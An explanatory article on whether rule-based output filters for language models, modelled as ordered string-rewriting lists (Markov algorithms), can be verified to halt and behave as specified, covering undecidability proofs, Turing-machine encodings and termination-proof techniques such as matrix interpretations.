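# Can a rule-based output filter for a language model be verified to halt and behave as specified?

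## What an ordered rewriting filter is, and what there is to verify

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies that deploy one rarely send its output straight to the reader. A second program, the output filter, first passes, alters or withholds the text. Some output filters consist entirely of rules written by a person, such as "replace this phrase by that one". Verifying such a filter means checking that it finishes on every input and that its output is what its author wanted. For filters that apply their replacements repeatedly, computability theory rules out any general method of checking either property, even though the rules seem simple enough to check completely before the filter is switched on. Many individual filters may still be verifiable, and the answer for a given filter often depends on a small feature of its rules.

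### Filters made of rules

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual safeguards around a deployed model: banned phrases, classifiers trained to detect harmful content, a second language model acting as judge, and, for models that run code or operate other software, a monitor that can stop each action. Banned phrases are plainly rules, classifiers and judges are learned, and a monitor can be rule-based or learned.

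Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial product from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, combines rules with learned filters. According to AWS's manual page *Create your guardrail*, the word filter blocks exact matches of words the customer enters, such as a competitor's name, while a separate content filter detects broad categories such as hate and violence. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a mode that masks personally identifiable information, for example by replacing an e-mail address with the tag `{EMAIL}`. A machine-learning model finds the standard kinds of personal data, and customers can add their own regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern that describes many texts, such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" for a US social security number.

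NVIDIA publishes an open-source toolkit of "programmable guardrails", or rails. With the rail described in NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, a developer lists patterns, such as the word "confidential". If the model's output matches one of them, the toolkit sends the user a stock refusal and aborts the flow. Other rails, described in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library*, use a language model to check the output instead.

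Models that act as agents also produce tool calls, which are requests for another program to take an action, such as sending a message or writing a file. A text filter can miss these calls. AWS warns that if a model passes a customer's e-mail address to a file-writing tool, the filter leaves the address unmasked. A tool-call gate covers this gap with rules that check the requested action and allow or block it.

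One reason to use learned classifiers is that rules match wording, which is easy to disguise. The exchange classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluate an output together with the surrounding conversation to catch obfuscated content. Their judgement is not written down as a list of rules to prove things about, but developers can measure how often they err.

Rules that change the text are harder to verify than rules that only allow or block it, because the changed text may match a rule again.

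### The ordered rule list

A rewrite rule is an instruction to replace one piece of text, its left side, with another, its right side. An ordered rule list is a sequence of such rules. In each round, the filter finds the highest rule in the list whose left side occurs anywhere in the text and applies it once, at the leftmost occurrence. It then returns to the top of the list with the new text. The run ends when no left side occurs in the text, or when the filter has just applied a rule marked as final. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Normal algorithm* gives this definition under the name that the Soviet mathematician A. A. Markov used; many English texts say "Markov algorithm". *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) gives an example in which the rule `ss` → `tr` turns "mississipi" into "mitrissipi" and leaves the other `ss` for the next round, because each round makes only one replacement.

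Here is a short list that a shop might attach to its chatbot:

1. `!!` → `!`
2. `Acme` → `[rival]`
3. `cheap` → `affordable` (final)

And here is its run on a short text:

| Step | Rule | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | Acme is cheap, cheap!!! |
| 1 | 1 | Acme is cheap, cheap!! |
| 2 | 1 | Acme is cheap, cheap! |
| 3 | 2 | [rival] is cheap, cheap! |
| 4 | 3 | [rival] is affordable, cheap! |

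The filter processes the exclamation marks first, although they come last in the sentence, because rule order takes precedence over text order. One "cheap" remains because rule 3 is final and ends the run. If rule 3 were an ordinary rule, the filter would replace the remaining "cheap" in a fifth step and then stop because no rule matched.

Markov's rules have literal text on their left sides, whereas practical filters allow patterns. The difference matters less than one might expect, because a pattern that matches finitely many texts is shorthand for that many literal rules. York University's lecture notes *Markov (or normal) algoithms* use the same kind of shorthand. A literal phrase is also a pattern, so any property that is hard to verify for literal rules is at least as hard to verify for patterns.

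The idea came out of a question in algebra. In 1914 the Norwegian mathematician Axel Thue asked for a method to decide whether one text can be turned into another using replacement rules that work in both directions. Markov and the American logician Emil Post independently proved in 1947 that no such method exists. According to Kushner (2017), in *Kurt Gödel and the constructive Mathematics of A.A. Markov*, Markov developed normal algorithms to present this result, first published on them in 1951 and followed with a monograph in 1954. The preface to the English version of Markov (1958), *The Theory of Algorithms*, explains that a vague notion of "algorithm" was good enough while mathematicians only announced algorithms they had found, but they needed an exact definition to prove that a problem has *no* algorithm. Markov thought the existing definitions were complicated and indirect.

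The formalism was created to prove impossibility results and was later used in ordinary software. Wolfram Science's *History [of sequential substitution systems]* describes rules of this type in text editors from the 1960s onward, such as TECO and ed, and in the string-processing languages SNOBOL and Perl.

### A loop by accident

Suppose an editor dislikes "AI" as a bare noun and adds the rule `AI` → `an AI system` to a filter that repeats its rules until nothing matches. On the text "AI helps" the run goes:

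- AI helps
- an AI system helps
- an an AI system system helps
- an an an AI system system system helps

The filter never stops, because the rule's right side contains its left side and every replacement creates another match. Each round makes the text ten characters longer. A second "AI" further along is never replaced, since the leftmost match is always the same one. A filter that scanned the text once without rereading its own output could apply the same rule without looping, and a cap on the number of rounds would at least end the run.

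An attentive author will catch that mistake by looking at the rule. Loops that several rules produce together are harder to see. York University gives this list, in which "nothing" stands for the empty text:

1. `ad` → `dc` (final)
2. `ba` → nothing
3. `a` → `bc`
4. `bc` → `bba`
5. nothing → `a`

The empty text counts as occurring in front of the first letter, so rule 5 puts an `a` at the front whenever no other rule matches. Starting from `dcb`, the list produces `adcb` and then `dccb`, where the final rule ends the run. Starting from `bdc`, which has the same letters in another order, it produces `abdc`, `bcbdc`, `bbabdc` and then `bbdc`, which is the original text with one more `b` in front. The same four steps then add another `b` each time they repeat, so the run never ends.

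### What the order changes

Most theorems about string rewriting concern unordered systems, which use the same kind of rules but let any of them fire at any match. One text can then have several runs with different results. Kfoury (2026), in *String Rewriting Systems*, gives the pair `ab` → `ba` and `bc` → `cb`. These rules can turn `aabc` into either `baac` or `aacb`, and no rule applies to either result. An ordered list has exactly one run per text. For `aabc`, that run ends in `baac` if `ab` → `ba` is the first rule and in `aacb` if `bc` → `cb` is first.

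Order can also decide whether a filter halts at all. Take this list:

1. `a` → `b`
2. `ab` → `aab`

As an ordered list, the rules halt on every text. Rule 2 can match only texts that contain an `a`, but rule 1 matches all of those and comes first, so rule 2 never applies. Each step therefore turns one `a` into a `b`, and rewriting a text with seven `a`s stops after seven steps.

Without the order, the text `ab` can grow forever, to `aab`, `aaab`, `aaaab` and so on, if rule 2 fires every time. Rule 1 could end the growth, but an unordered system counts as halting only if *every* possible run ends. If the rules are ordered but rule 2 comes first, the filter must apply `ab` → `aab` each time, so it never halts on `ab`.

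If the unordered system is proved to have no endless runs, the ordered list also halts on every text. Every step of the ordered list is also a step that the unordered system permits, and a final rule can only end a run sooner, so an endless run of the ordered list would contain an endless run of the unordered system. The converse does not follow. *Termination of rewriting strategies* likewise defines a strategy as a policy for choosing the next step, under which rewriting can only produce what ordinary rewriting could also have produced.

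The reverse fails, as the list with `a` → `b` on top shows. This matters when using automatic tools to check halting. Thiemann, Sternagel and Giesl (2010), in *Loops under Strategies... Continued*, observe that nearly all techniques for *disproving* halting search for a loop, and that they usually ignore the strategy. A system with a loop may still halt under the strategy that a real programming language uses. Their procedures therefore take a loop that a tool has found and decide whether it remains a loop under one of several strategies, mostly ones that fix where in an expression the next step happens. Similarly, if a tool for unordered systems proves halting, the ordered filter halts too, but if the tool finds a loop, somebody still has to check whether the filter, with its fixed order and leftmost matches, would follow it.

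### Three questions to ask of a filter

Verifying a filter can mean checking that it halts on a particular text, that it halts on every text, or that its output meets a specification, which is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. A filter can pass one of these checks and fail another.

York University's list halts on `dcb` but not on every text, so halting on one text and halting on every text are separate questions. Kfoury calls the first *local termination* and the second *global* or *uniform termination*, and reports that for finite unordered systems no algorithm decides either in general. Global termination is harder to confirm. If a filter halts on a given text, running it will eventually show this, though running it can't show that it will never halt. Running the filter can't confirm that it halts on every text, because there are infinitely many texts to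 try.

The gap is clear when both sides of every rule have the same length. The text's length then never changes, and with a finite alphabet only finitely many texts have that length. Every run must either stop or return to an earlier text, so a finite search can determine whether the system halts on a given text. Yet Kfoury notes that halting on *every* text remains undecidable for unordered systems of this kind.

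The outputs a model can produce determine which of the two an operator needs. Amer and colleagues assume in their main theorem that any finite string is a possible output. Under that assumption, testing the filter on a sample of texts, however large, does not answer the question.

Meeting a specification is a further demand. The "AI" filter has an easy repair:

1. `an AI system` → `an AI system` (final)
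2. `AI` → `an AI system`

This list halts on every text within two steps. It rewrites "AI beats AI" as "an AI system beats AI" and stops, leaving the second "AI" unchanged. If the specification requires that no bare "AI" remain, the repaired filter violates it, even though it always halts.

Verifying the rules also requires a separate specification to compare them with. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output, which also blocked a handful of other names. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The filter had correctly applied a list that included a name it should not have.

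For filters that only allow or block outputs, the specification is a policy, which Amer and colleagues define as a set of forbidden outputs. They call the filter a guard. A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A guard that blocks every output is sound but useless, so soundness alone is a weak guarantee.

### What "undecidable" means

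A yes-or-no question about a class of objects is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every member of the class. Whether an ordered rule list halts on every text is undecidable because such lists can carry out any computation. This result concerns the class as a whole. For any single list, the answer is either yes or no, and some trivial program prints it, but we have to find out which program that is. This is often easy. Counting the `a`s proves that `a` → `b` followed by `ab` → `aab` always halts, and a look at the rule for "AI" shows that it does not. Undecidability rules out a tool that accepts every rule list and always returns the right verdict, but a tool that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be right whenever it gives a yes or no. Some narrower classes are also easy to verify. For example, if every rule makes the text shorter, every run must end.

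## A rule list that can run any program: why undecidability carries over

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. The result carries over to rule lists because a fixed procedure can convert any program into a rule list that behaves the same way. A tool that decided halting for every rule list could therefore decide it for every program, which Turing proved impossible.

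Most published versions of this argument concern unordered systems. They don't prove undecidability for ordered lists, because a fixed order can end a run that would otherwise go on forever, as it did for `a` → `b` followed by `ab` → `aab`. For ordered lists, the recipe has to produce rules of which at most one can apply at each step.

### A machine written as text

Turing's proof uses a very simple model of a computer, the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into cells with one letter in each, a head that stands on one cell, and a finite number of states. Its program is a table of entries such as "in state q, if the head is on the letter a, write b, move one cell left or right, and switch to state p." The machine halts in a state that has no entries. Unused cells hold a blank, written `_` here.

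To write such a machine as text, put the tape between the end signs `#` and `$`, and put the state directly in front of the letter under the head. The text `#1R1$` then describes a tape containing 11, with the machine in state R and its head on the second 1. Each table entry becomes one or more rewrite rules:

- A move to the right becomes `qa` → `bp`.
- A move to the left becomes `cqa` → `pcb`, with a separate rule for each tape letter c, because the head has to jump over whatever letter stands there.
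- At the right end, `q$` → `q_$` adds a blank cell.
- At the left end, `#qa` → `#p_b` adds a blank cell during a left move.

Here is a small machine that adds one to a binary number. In state R, the head moves to the right end of the number. In state C, for "carry", it moves back left, changing each 1 to a 0 until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it changes to a 1. The machine then enters state H and halts. In the rules, c stands for any of `0`, `1` and `_`, so the nine lines are shorthand for thirteen literal rules.

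1. `R0` → `0R`
2. `R1` → `1R`
3. `R$` → `R_$`
4. `cR_` → `Cc_`
5. `#R_` → `#C__`
6. `cC1` → `Cc0`
7. `#C1` → `#C_0`
8. `C0` → `1H`
9. `C_` → `1H`

Started on 11, which is three in binary, the list produces 100, which is four:

| Step | Rule | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | `#R11$` |
| 1 | 2 | `#1R1$` |
| 2 | 2 | `#11R$` |
| 3 | 3 | `#11R_$` |
| 4 | 4 | `#1C1_$` |
| 5 | 6 | `#C10_$` |
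| 6 | 7 | `#C_00_$` |
| 7 | 9 | `#1H00_$` |

The left side of every rule contains exactly one state letter, and so does the text at every step. Any match must therefore include that letter, and the letters next to it determine which rule applies. Reordering the thirteen rules, or replacing the rightmost match instead of the leftmost, would give the same run.

Given any Turing machine and input, a short program can write out an ordered list of rules and a starting text such that the filter halts on that text if and only if the machine halts on that input. A checker that decided halting for every ordered list and every text would therefore also decide halting for every program. We could then write a program E that reads a program's source code and uses the checker to determine whether that program halts when given its own source code. E runs forever if the checker says yes and stops if it says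 no. When E is given its own source code, the checker's answer is wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists.

Finkel and Halava (2026) use a more elaborate encoding in *On the Complexity of the Bi-infinite Post Correspondence Problem*. They merge the state and the letter under the head into one symbol, and after each step their rules carry a record of it to the left end of the text and store it in front of `#`, so a run can be followed backwards as well as forwards. Their theorem is about unordered systems, but a text with a single marked symbol has at most one possible next text, so rule order makes no difference there either. Halting on a given text is undecidable even for systems this constrained.

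### Running the machine on ordinary output

A language model does not normally write `#R11$`. For the proof to apply to ordinary output, the filter has to set up the machine itself, and here the order of the rules becomes useful:

1. `H` → nothing (final)
2. `R0` → `0R`
3. `R1` → `1R`
4. `cR_` → `Cc_`
5. `R_` → `C__`
6. `R` → `R_`
7. `cC1` → `Cc0`
8. `C1` → `C_0`
9. `C0` → `1H`
10. `C_` → `1H`
11. nothing → `R`

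On the plain text `11`, only the last rule matches. It puts an `R` at the front, and the machine runs as before. The order of the rules replaces the end signs. Rule 6 could match any `R`, but it comes after the other rules for `R`, so it fires only when the head has run off the end of the text. After nine steps the filter stops with `100_`, where `_` is a leftover blank. Rule 1 has to be final, because otherwise rule 11 would restart the machine on its own result and the filter would count upwards forever.

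For a general program, the tape letters include every character the model can produce, and the table has an entry for each letter in every state except H. The filter then halts on a piece of ordinary text if and only if the program halts on that text.

This argument assumes that the model's output never contains the state markers. The assumption fails if the markers are capital letters, because the text "HELLO" triggers the final rule at once and two `R`s start two heads. An author would instead pick obscure characters, such as Unicode's private-use characters, but a model might emit even these. A safer method is to delete all marker characters in one scan before the rules begin. The argument then holds for any string the model writes.

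Halting would still be undecidable without the assumption. For halting on one given text, nothing changes, because the proof can choose the text. For halting on every text, the model could now write out a computation that is already partway through, so the question becomes whether the machine halts from every configuration, including ones that no proper run reaches. This is the uniform halting problem, which is also undecidable, and the lecture slides *Termination* use it to show that halting on every input is undecidable for unordered rules. The same proof works for ordered lists with end signs, provided that the cells to the left of a head use a separate set of letters. Two heads in one text then never read what the other has written, and the order of the rules affects only which head moves next.

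Correct behaviour is no easier to check than halting. If rule 1 instead replaces `H` with a forbidden word that the machine itself never writes, the filter, started on the empty text, outputs that word exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide, for every rule list and text, whether the filter outputs a forbidden word would therefore also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends this result to practically every property of what a program computes.

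### Two degrees of difficulty

Whether a filter halts on a given text and whether it halts on every text are both undecidable, but the second problem is harder. A filter halts on a text w if *there is* a number n such that the run is over after n steps. It halts on every text if *for every* w *there is* such an n. A computer can check any particular w and n by running the filter for n steps. Logicians classify undecidable problems by how many phrases like "there is" and "for every" come before such a checkable condition, and in what order. Halting on a given text needs only one "there is", so it belongs to the class Σ₁, while halting on every text needs "for every … there is" and belongs to Π₂.

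Endrullis, Geuvers and Zantema (2009) proved in *Degrees of Undecidability in Rewriting* that these descriptions cannot be simplified. Halting from one starting point is Σ₁-complete, and halting from every starting point is Π₂-complete. A problem is complete for a class when every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Their theorem concerns unordered rules that may contain variables. Kfoury gives the same degrees for plain strings and compares them with the questions of whether a Turing machine halts on one input and whether it halts on all inputs. The eleven-rule construction carries both questions over to ordered lists, so the degrees are the same there.

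Whether a filter halts on a given text is a Σ₁ problem, so if it does halt, running it will eventually confirm this. Whether a filter halts on all texts is a Π₂-complete problem, so no procedure, including testing, can confirm every filter that does or identify every filter that doesn't.

By the same reasoning, no formal proof system can prove halting for every filter that halts on all texts, provided that a computer can check its proofs and every statement it proves is true. If a system could do this, a program could generate all possible proofs one after another and eventually confirm every such filter. This is impossible because deciding whether a filter halts on all texts is Π₂-complete. The slides *Termination* state the weaker result that any halting test which always gives an answer must fail to recognize some rule sets that halt.

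Failure can be hard to recognise as well. It would be convenient if every endless run sooner or later repeated itself, but Kfoury gives three rules, simplified from work by Alfons Geser and Hans Zantema, for which this is not so:

1. `ba` → `da`
2. `bd` → `db`
3. `ad` → `abb`

At least one rule matches any text that begins and ends with `a` and has one or more letters in between, all of them `b` or `d`. The shortest examples are `aba` and `ada`. If the middle part begins with `d`, rule 3 matches. If it ends with `b`, rule 1 matches. If it begins with `b` and ends with `d`, it must contain a `b` directly before a `d`, so rule 2 matches. Each rule leaves the text in the same general form, so there is always a next step, whatever the order of the rules. No text ever repeats, because rule 3 makes the text longer, no rule makes it shorter, and rules 1 and 2 can apply only a limited number of times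 before rule 3 must apply again. Checking for a repeated text would therefore never reveal that the run doesn't halt. Growth alone doesn't prove it either, because many runs that halt also grow for a while.

### How little is needed

Short, simple rules are enough for undecidability. According to *Mechanized Undecidability of Higher-order beta-Matching (Extended Version)* (2026), rules of the form `ab` → `cd`, which replace two letters with two letters, can represent the transitions of any Turing machine. The encoding again merges the state and the letter under the head into a single symbol, such as [qa], so a move to the right becomes [qa]c → b[pc]. The undecidable question in that paper is whether unordered rules of this form can turn a row of zeros into an equally long row of ones, for some length. This question is about which texts are reachable, and halting needs a separate argument.

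A. Caron proved in 1991 that halting on all inputs is undecidable for unordered systems in which no rule changes the length of the text. Caron's proof, as Kfoury summarises it, treats the text as the tape of a Turing machine that cannot leave the cells its input occupies. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts on all inputs, so none can decide it for these rule systems either.

For such rules, a finite search settles whether a list stops on any single text, but whether it stops on every text is undecidable, because the answer can depend on whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose a rule list uses the cells of its text to simulate some program from a blank start and to count the steps. The list stops if it runs out of cells or the count reaches its limit. If the simulated program halts before that, the list wipes the cells and starts the simulation again. When the program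 never halts, the list stops on every text. When the program does halt, perhaps after a trillion steps, the list runs forever on any text with enough room for those steps, even though it stops on all shorter texts. Wiping the cells also handles forged texts, since the second simulation is bound to be genuine. The construction works for ordered lists as well if separate letters keep several heads apart, as before.

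Rules that preserve length are still somewhat easier to check than rules in general. Trying all texts in order of length, and searching each one completely, will eventually find a failure if there is one. But even for these rules, testing can never confirm that there is none.

Matiyasevich and Sénizergues (1996), in *Decision Problems for Semi-Thue Systems with a Few Rules*, proved that halting on a given text and halting on every text are both undecidable even for unordered systems with only three rules. One of the three rules in their construction is very long, so a filter with few rules is not necessarily small. The theorem does not carry over to ordered lists of three rules, since a fixed order may prevent the endless runs.

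As of June 2026, when Kfoury listed the question as open, nobody knew whether an algorithm could decide, for every unordered system with one rule, whether the system halts on every text. Dauchet (1991), an entry in the rewriting community's list of open problems, already describes a version of this question as long-standing. Opinion seems to lean towards such an algorithm existing, or at least does not rule one out. Geser, Waldmann and Wenzel (2016), in *Symbolic Enumeration of 1-Rule SRS*, remark that any sufficiently complex decision problem must have small hard instances, and that halting for one rule "could be decidable".

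Many single rules are still easy, such as those that shorten the text and those that, like `AI` → `an AI system`, recreate their own left side. Other rules can create a new match only together with the neighbouring text, when the end of one side is also the beginning of the other. Geser (2002), in *Termination of String Rewriting Rules that have One Pair of Overlaps*, reports W. Kurth's criterion that a rule halts on every text if its right side does not contain its left side and such overlaps are missing in at least one direction. The rule `cheap` → `affordable` meets this criterion, since no ending of "cheap" is a beginning of "affordable". Geser then solved the case with exactly one overlap in each direction. Such a rule halts on every text unless it has a loop of one, two or three steps, which a program can look for.

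An output filter with one rule always replaces the leftmost match, so its author faces a slightly different problem from the open one. Kfoury reports that the problem is decidable under a leftmost strategy, which would settle the matter for such filters, and credits a 2004 article by Alfons Geser, Dieter Hofbauer and Johannes Waldmann in the *Journal of Symbolic Computation*. The article is hard to find. Its title does not appear on the volume's contents page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Journal of Symbolic Computation, Volume 38, 2004*, and the cited page numbers fall inside a paper on cryptographic protocols. The title is also missing from dblp's publication lists for two of the three supposed authors, *Dieter Hofbauer* and *Johannes Waldmann*.

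*Match-Bounded String Rewriting Systems*, which Geser, Hofbauer and Waldmann published around that time, describes a method for proving that rules halt. The method works for some systems and is not a decision procedure for leftmost rewriting. The citation may be a mix-up with *Termination of Single-Threaded One-Rule Semi-Thue Systems* (Moczydłowski and Geser, 2005), which studies rules that never leave a choice of where to apply them. That paper covers only some one-rule systems and calls the general problem open. The claim about leftmost rewriting could still be true, but the citation does not support it.

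### What follows for a single filter

The proof that ordered rule lists are undecidable relies on three properties of the filter. Its rules may take any form, so the filter's author can copy a machine's table into them. It may repeat the rules without limit, so a simulated computation can take as long as it needs. The texts can be any length, so the simulated machine never runs out of tape. If a filter lacks one of these properties, it may be possible to check it completely. If every rule shortens the text, a run takes at most as many steps as the text has characters. If the filter applies each rule in a single scan, no rule rereads its own output. If neither the input nor any later text can exceed a fixed length, there are only finitely many texts to check, though perhaps far too many in practice.

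The theorem rules out only a universal checker, one that works on every rule list, including strange ones built to simulate Turing machines. People usually write output filters for simpler tasks, such as removing phone numbers or a competitor's name. The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a given filter halts, or from building a termination checker that succeeds on most of the lists people actually write.

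Even the binary counter is easy to verify, although it is built by the same construction that makes the general problem undecidable. On a text of n binary digits, the eleven-rule version takes one step to insert the marker, n steps to move right, and two to add a blank and turn round. The carry takes at most n steps, and two more write the last 1 and remove the marker. The filter therefore always stops within 2n + 5 steps, and the text `11` reaches this bound by taking nine.

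A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. Translated into rules, it becomes a single fixed filter for which no algorithm can decide, given any text, whether the filter halts on it. An operator who requires halting on every text can rule this filter out, however, because some of the programs it runs never end.

The harder cases are lists that may well halt on every text, although nobody knows how to prove it. In *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture*, Yolcu, Aaronson and Heule (2021) built one from the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Their unordered system of rules carries out this procedure on numbers written in a mixture of binary and ternary digits, and it halts on every text if and only if the conjecture is true. Verifying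 that it halts is therefore as hard as proving the conjecture. Their program for finding halting proofs proved several weaker versions of the conjecture but not the conjecture itself. Undecidability does not explain that failure, because the question concerns a single system.

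## Three short rules that resisted proof: what static termination checkers can do

A termination checker tries to prove that a rule set halts on every text by reasoning about the rules, without running them. Since no reliable checker can succeed on every rule set that halts, the author of a filter needs to know how far the available methods reach. In 2005 these three rules were beyond all of them:

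1. `aa` → `bc`
2. `bb` → `ac`
3. `cc` → `ab`

The three rules replace any doubled letter in a string of a's, b's and c's with the other two letters in alphabetical order. Zantema (2005), in *Problem #104*, asked whether this can go on forever. Every tool in that year's Termination Competition, a contest between termination checkers, had failed on the system. The question was added to the rewriting community's RTA List of Open Problems on 18 July. Hofbauer and Waldmann (2005), in *Termination of {aa → cb, bb → ca, cc → ba}*, proved that the rules always halt, and dated their proof 3 August, about two weeks after the question was listed.

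The length of the text never changes, so it can't serve as a measure of progress. Counting letters doesn't work either, because the same argument would apply to a variant that can run forever. Zantema mentions this variant, the chameleon problem, in which the two equal letters need not be neighbours. For example, a text with two `a`s and two `b`s can return to the same four letters in three steps. The `a`s become a `b` and a `c`, which leaves three `b`s and a `c`. Two of the `b`s then become an `a` and a `c`, and finally the two `c`s become an `a` and a `b`. A correct proof that the original rules halt therefore has to use the order of the letters.

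### Weights and functions

The simplest method gives each letter a weight, a whole number that is zero or more, and adds up the weights in the text. If every rule lowers the total, the filter halts, and it takes at most as many steps as the starting total. Rules that shorten the text are the special case in which every letter weighs 1. Finding weights means solving a few linear inequalities, which computers do quickly.

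For Zantema's rules there are no such weights. Two copies of the lightest letter would have to outweigh the other two letters together.

Weights also fail on rules that only rearrange text, because both sides contain the same characters and so weigh the same. Yolcu and colleagues use `ab` → `ba` as an example. A punctuation filter that moves a comma in front of the space before it has the same form.

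Such rules need an interpretation, which assigns each letter a function on whole numbers. Applying the functions from right to left, starting with 0, gives the value of a text. Suppose `a` doubles a number and `b` adds one. If the text to the right of a match has the value x, then `ab` gives 2(x + 1) = 2x + 2, while `ba` gives 2x + 1, so replacing `ab` with `ba` lowers the value by one for every x. The functions must also be strictly increasing, meaning that a smaller input gives a smaller output, so that the letters to the left of the match don't undo the decrease. Both functions are strictly increasing, so the value of the whole text falls at every step. Since a whole number cannot fall forever, the rewriting must halt.

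### A complete proof, and a trillion steps

The rule `ab` → `bba` makes the text longer, and its right side has all the letters of its left side plus another `b`. No weights work, but a linear interpretation does. To find one, let `a` stand for px + q and `b` for rx + s, where p and r are at least 1 so that the functions increase. The two sides of the rule then have these values:

- `ab`: prx + ps + q
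- `bba`: r²px + r²q + rs + s

The left side must be larger than the right for every x. For large x this requires pr ≥ r²p, so r must be 1. The condition then becomes ps + q > q + 2s, or ps > 2s, which holds if s is at least 1 and p at least 3. The smallest solution sets `a` to 3x and `b` to x + 1. The left side is then 3x + 3 and the right side 3x + 2, so the rule halts on every text.

Here is the run on `aab`:

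| Text | Value |
|---|---|
| `aab` | 9 |
| `abba` | 6 |
| `bbaba` | 5 |
| `bbbbaa` | 4 |

The proof is complete, but a filter with this rule would still be useless. Each `b` that moves past an `a` becomes two `b`s. If the text consists of k letters `a` followed by one `b`, passing the rightmost `a` takes one step, the next takes two, the next four, and so on, for a total of 2ᵏ − 1 steps. For k = 40, an input of 41 characters takes about 1.1 trillion steps and produces about 1.1 trillion `b`s. At a million steps per second, the run would last almost 13 days. Two matches of `ab` never overlap, so the run has the same length whatever order the matches are chosen in.

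The bound on running time depends on the kind of proof. If a proof by weights works, the number of steps is at most proportional to the length of the text. The interpretation above guarantees only that the run takes fewer than 3ᵏ steps, which is about 12 quintillion for k = 40. An operator who needs the filter to finish within a second needs a much tighter bound or a cap on the number of steps.

### Keeping several numbers

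For some harmless rules, no interpretation that uses single whole numbers can prove that the filter halts. Suppose a filter applies the rule `**` → `* *`, which puts a space between two asterisks so that the reader's software does not display the text in bold. Every step removes one pair of adjacent asterisks, so the filter halts. But a strictly increasing function on whole numbers never makes a number smaller, so inserting a space cannot lower the value, whichever functions we choose.

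Two numbers are enough: u, the number of pairs of adjacent asterisks, and y, which is 1 if the text begins with an asterisk and 0 otherwise. Putting an asterisk in front changes (u, y) to (u + y, 1), and putting any other character in front changes it to (u, 0). The left side of the rule gives (u + y + 1, 1) and the right side gives (u + y, 1), so each step reduces u by one. Including y lets the calculation take neighbouring letters into account, as a proof for Zantema's rules must also do.

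Matrix interpretations generalise this idea. Each letter stands for a function on fixed-length lists of numbers, and each new entry is a sum of multiples of the old ones, plus a constant. Matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) are a compact way to write these functions.

Hofbauer and Waldmann used lists of four whole numbers (u, v, x, y) for Zantema's system. They worked with the mirror-image rules `aa` → `cb`, `bb` → `ca` and `cc` → `ba`. Reading every text backwards turns a run of one system into a run of the other, so a proof for either covers both. Their letters stand for these functions:

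- `a` gives (u + y, y, v + 2y + 2, v)
- `b` gives (u + v, 2v + y + 1, v, 0)
- `c` gives (u + 2y, x + y, v + 2y + 1, 0)

Suppose the text to the right of a match has the value (u, v, x, y). With `bb` in front of it, the first entry becomes (u + v) + (2v + y + 1), which is u + 3v + y + 1. With `ca` in front of it, the first entry becomes (u + y) + 2v. Replacing `bb` by `ca` therefore lowers the first entry by v + 1. The same calculation for the other entries and rules shows how much each replacement lowers each entry:

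| Rule | First entry | Second entry | Third entry | Fourth entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `aa` → `cb` | y | 0 | 0 | y |
| `bb` → `ca` | v + 1 | 2v + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `cc` → `ba` | 0 | 0 | x + 1 | 0 |

None of these amounts can be negative, so no rule raises any entry, and `bb` → `ca` always lowers the first by at least 1. Each letter in front of a match adds the old first entry to the new one, so the decrease carries through to the whole string. The rule `bb` → `ca` can therefore apply only finitely many times in any run. After its last use, only the other two rules remain, and weights are enough to show that they halt. If `a` and `c` weigh 1 and `b` weighs 0, both rules reduce the weight of the letters they replace from 2 to 1. The whole system therefore halts.

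On the text `aabb`, for example, one run goes through `cbbb`, `ccab`, `baab`, `bcbb`, `bcca`, `bbaa`, `caaa` and `ccba` to `baba`. The first entry starts at 4, and its values after each step are 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. It falls exactly when `bb` → `ca` applies.

The proof covers every run of the unordered system, so a filter with Zantema's three rules halts no matter what order its author lists them in.

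"Zantema's Problem" is the name of a different system, the single rule `aabb` → `bbbaaa`, which makes the text two letters longer at every step. Hofbauer and Waldmann (2006), in *Termination of String Rewriting with Matrix Interpretations*, proved that it halts by assigning a 5×5 matrix to each letter and multiplying the matrices along the text. The top right entry of the product is 1 for the left side of the rule and 0 for the right side, and no other entry increases. Both matrices have a 1 in the top left and bottom right corners, so the top right entry still decreases when the product includes the surrounding text.

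### How a program searches for a proof

A termination checker can treat the coefficients as unknowns, as in the calculation for `ab` → `bba`. It fixes the number of entries and the largest coefficient allowed, then looks for whole numbers that satisfy the inequalities for every rule. With three letters and four entries there are 60 unknowns. Even if each can only be 0, 1 or 2, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations, so checkers translate the inequalities into a logical formula and pass it to a satisfiability solver, a program that can rule out large groups of combinations at once.

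The method now works on systems close to Zantema's. In the 2023 competition, the checker ttt2 used 4×4 matrices to produce a termination proof for the rules `aa` → `cb`, `bb` → `ac` and `cc` → `ba`. The proof is archived in IsaFoR/CeTA's *Certification Problem*.

If the solver finds nothing, the tool can allow larger coefficients or more entries and try again. Yolcu and colleagues point out that a system halts exactly when some suitable interpretation exists, if interpretations can use any kind of function and values other than whole numbers. So every halting system has a proof of this general type, but that proof may lie outside every family that a tool searches.

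A narrow family can still be impossible to search completely. In 2024, Fabian Mitterwallner, Aart Middeldorp and René Thiemann proved that no algorithm can decide whether a linear interpretation exists for a given term rewriting system, even if the system has only one rule. Term rewriting works on nested expressions whose symbols can take several arguments, so the theorem does not automatically apply to rules on plain text.

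### Match bounds, and what they add about the output

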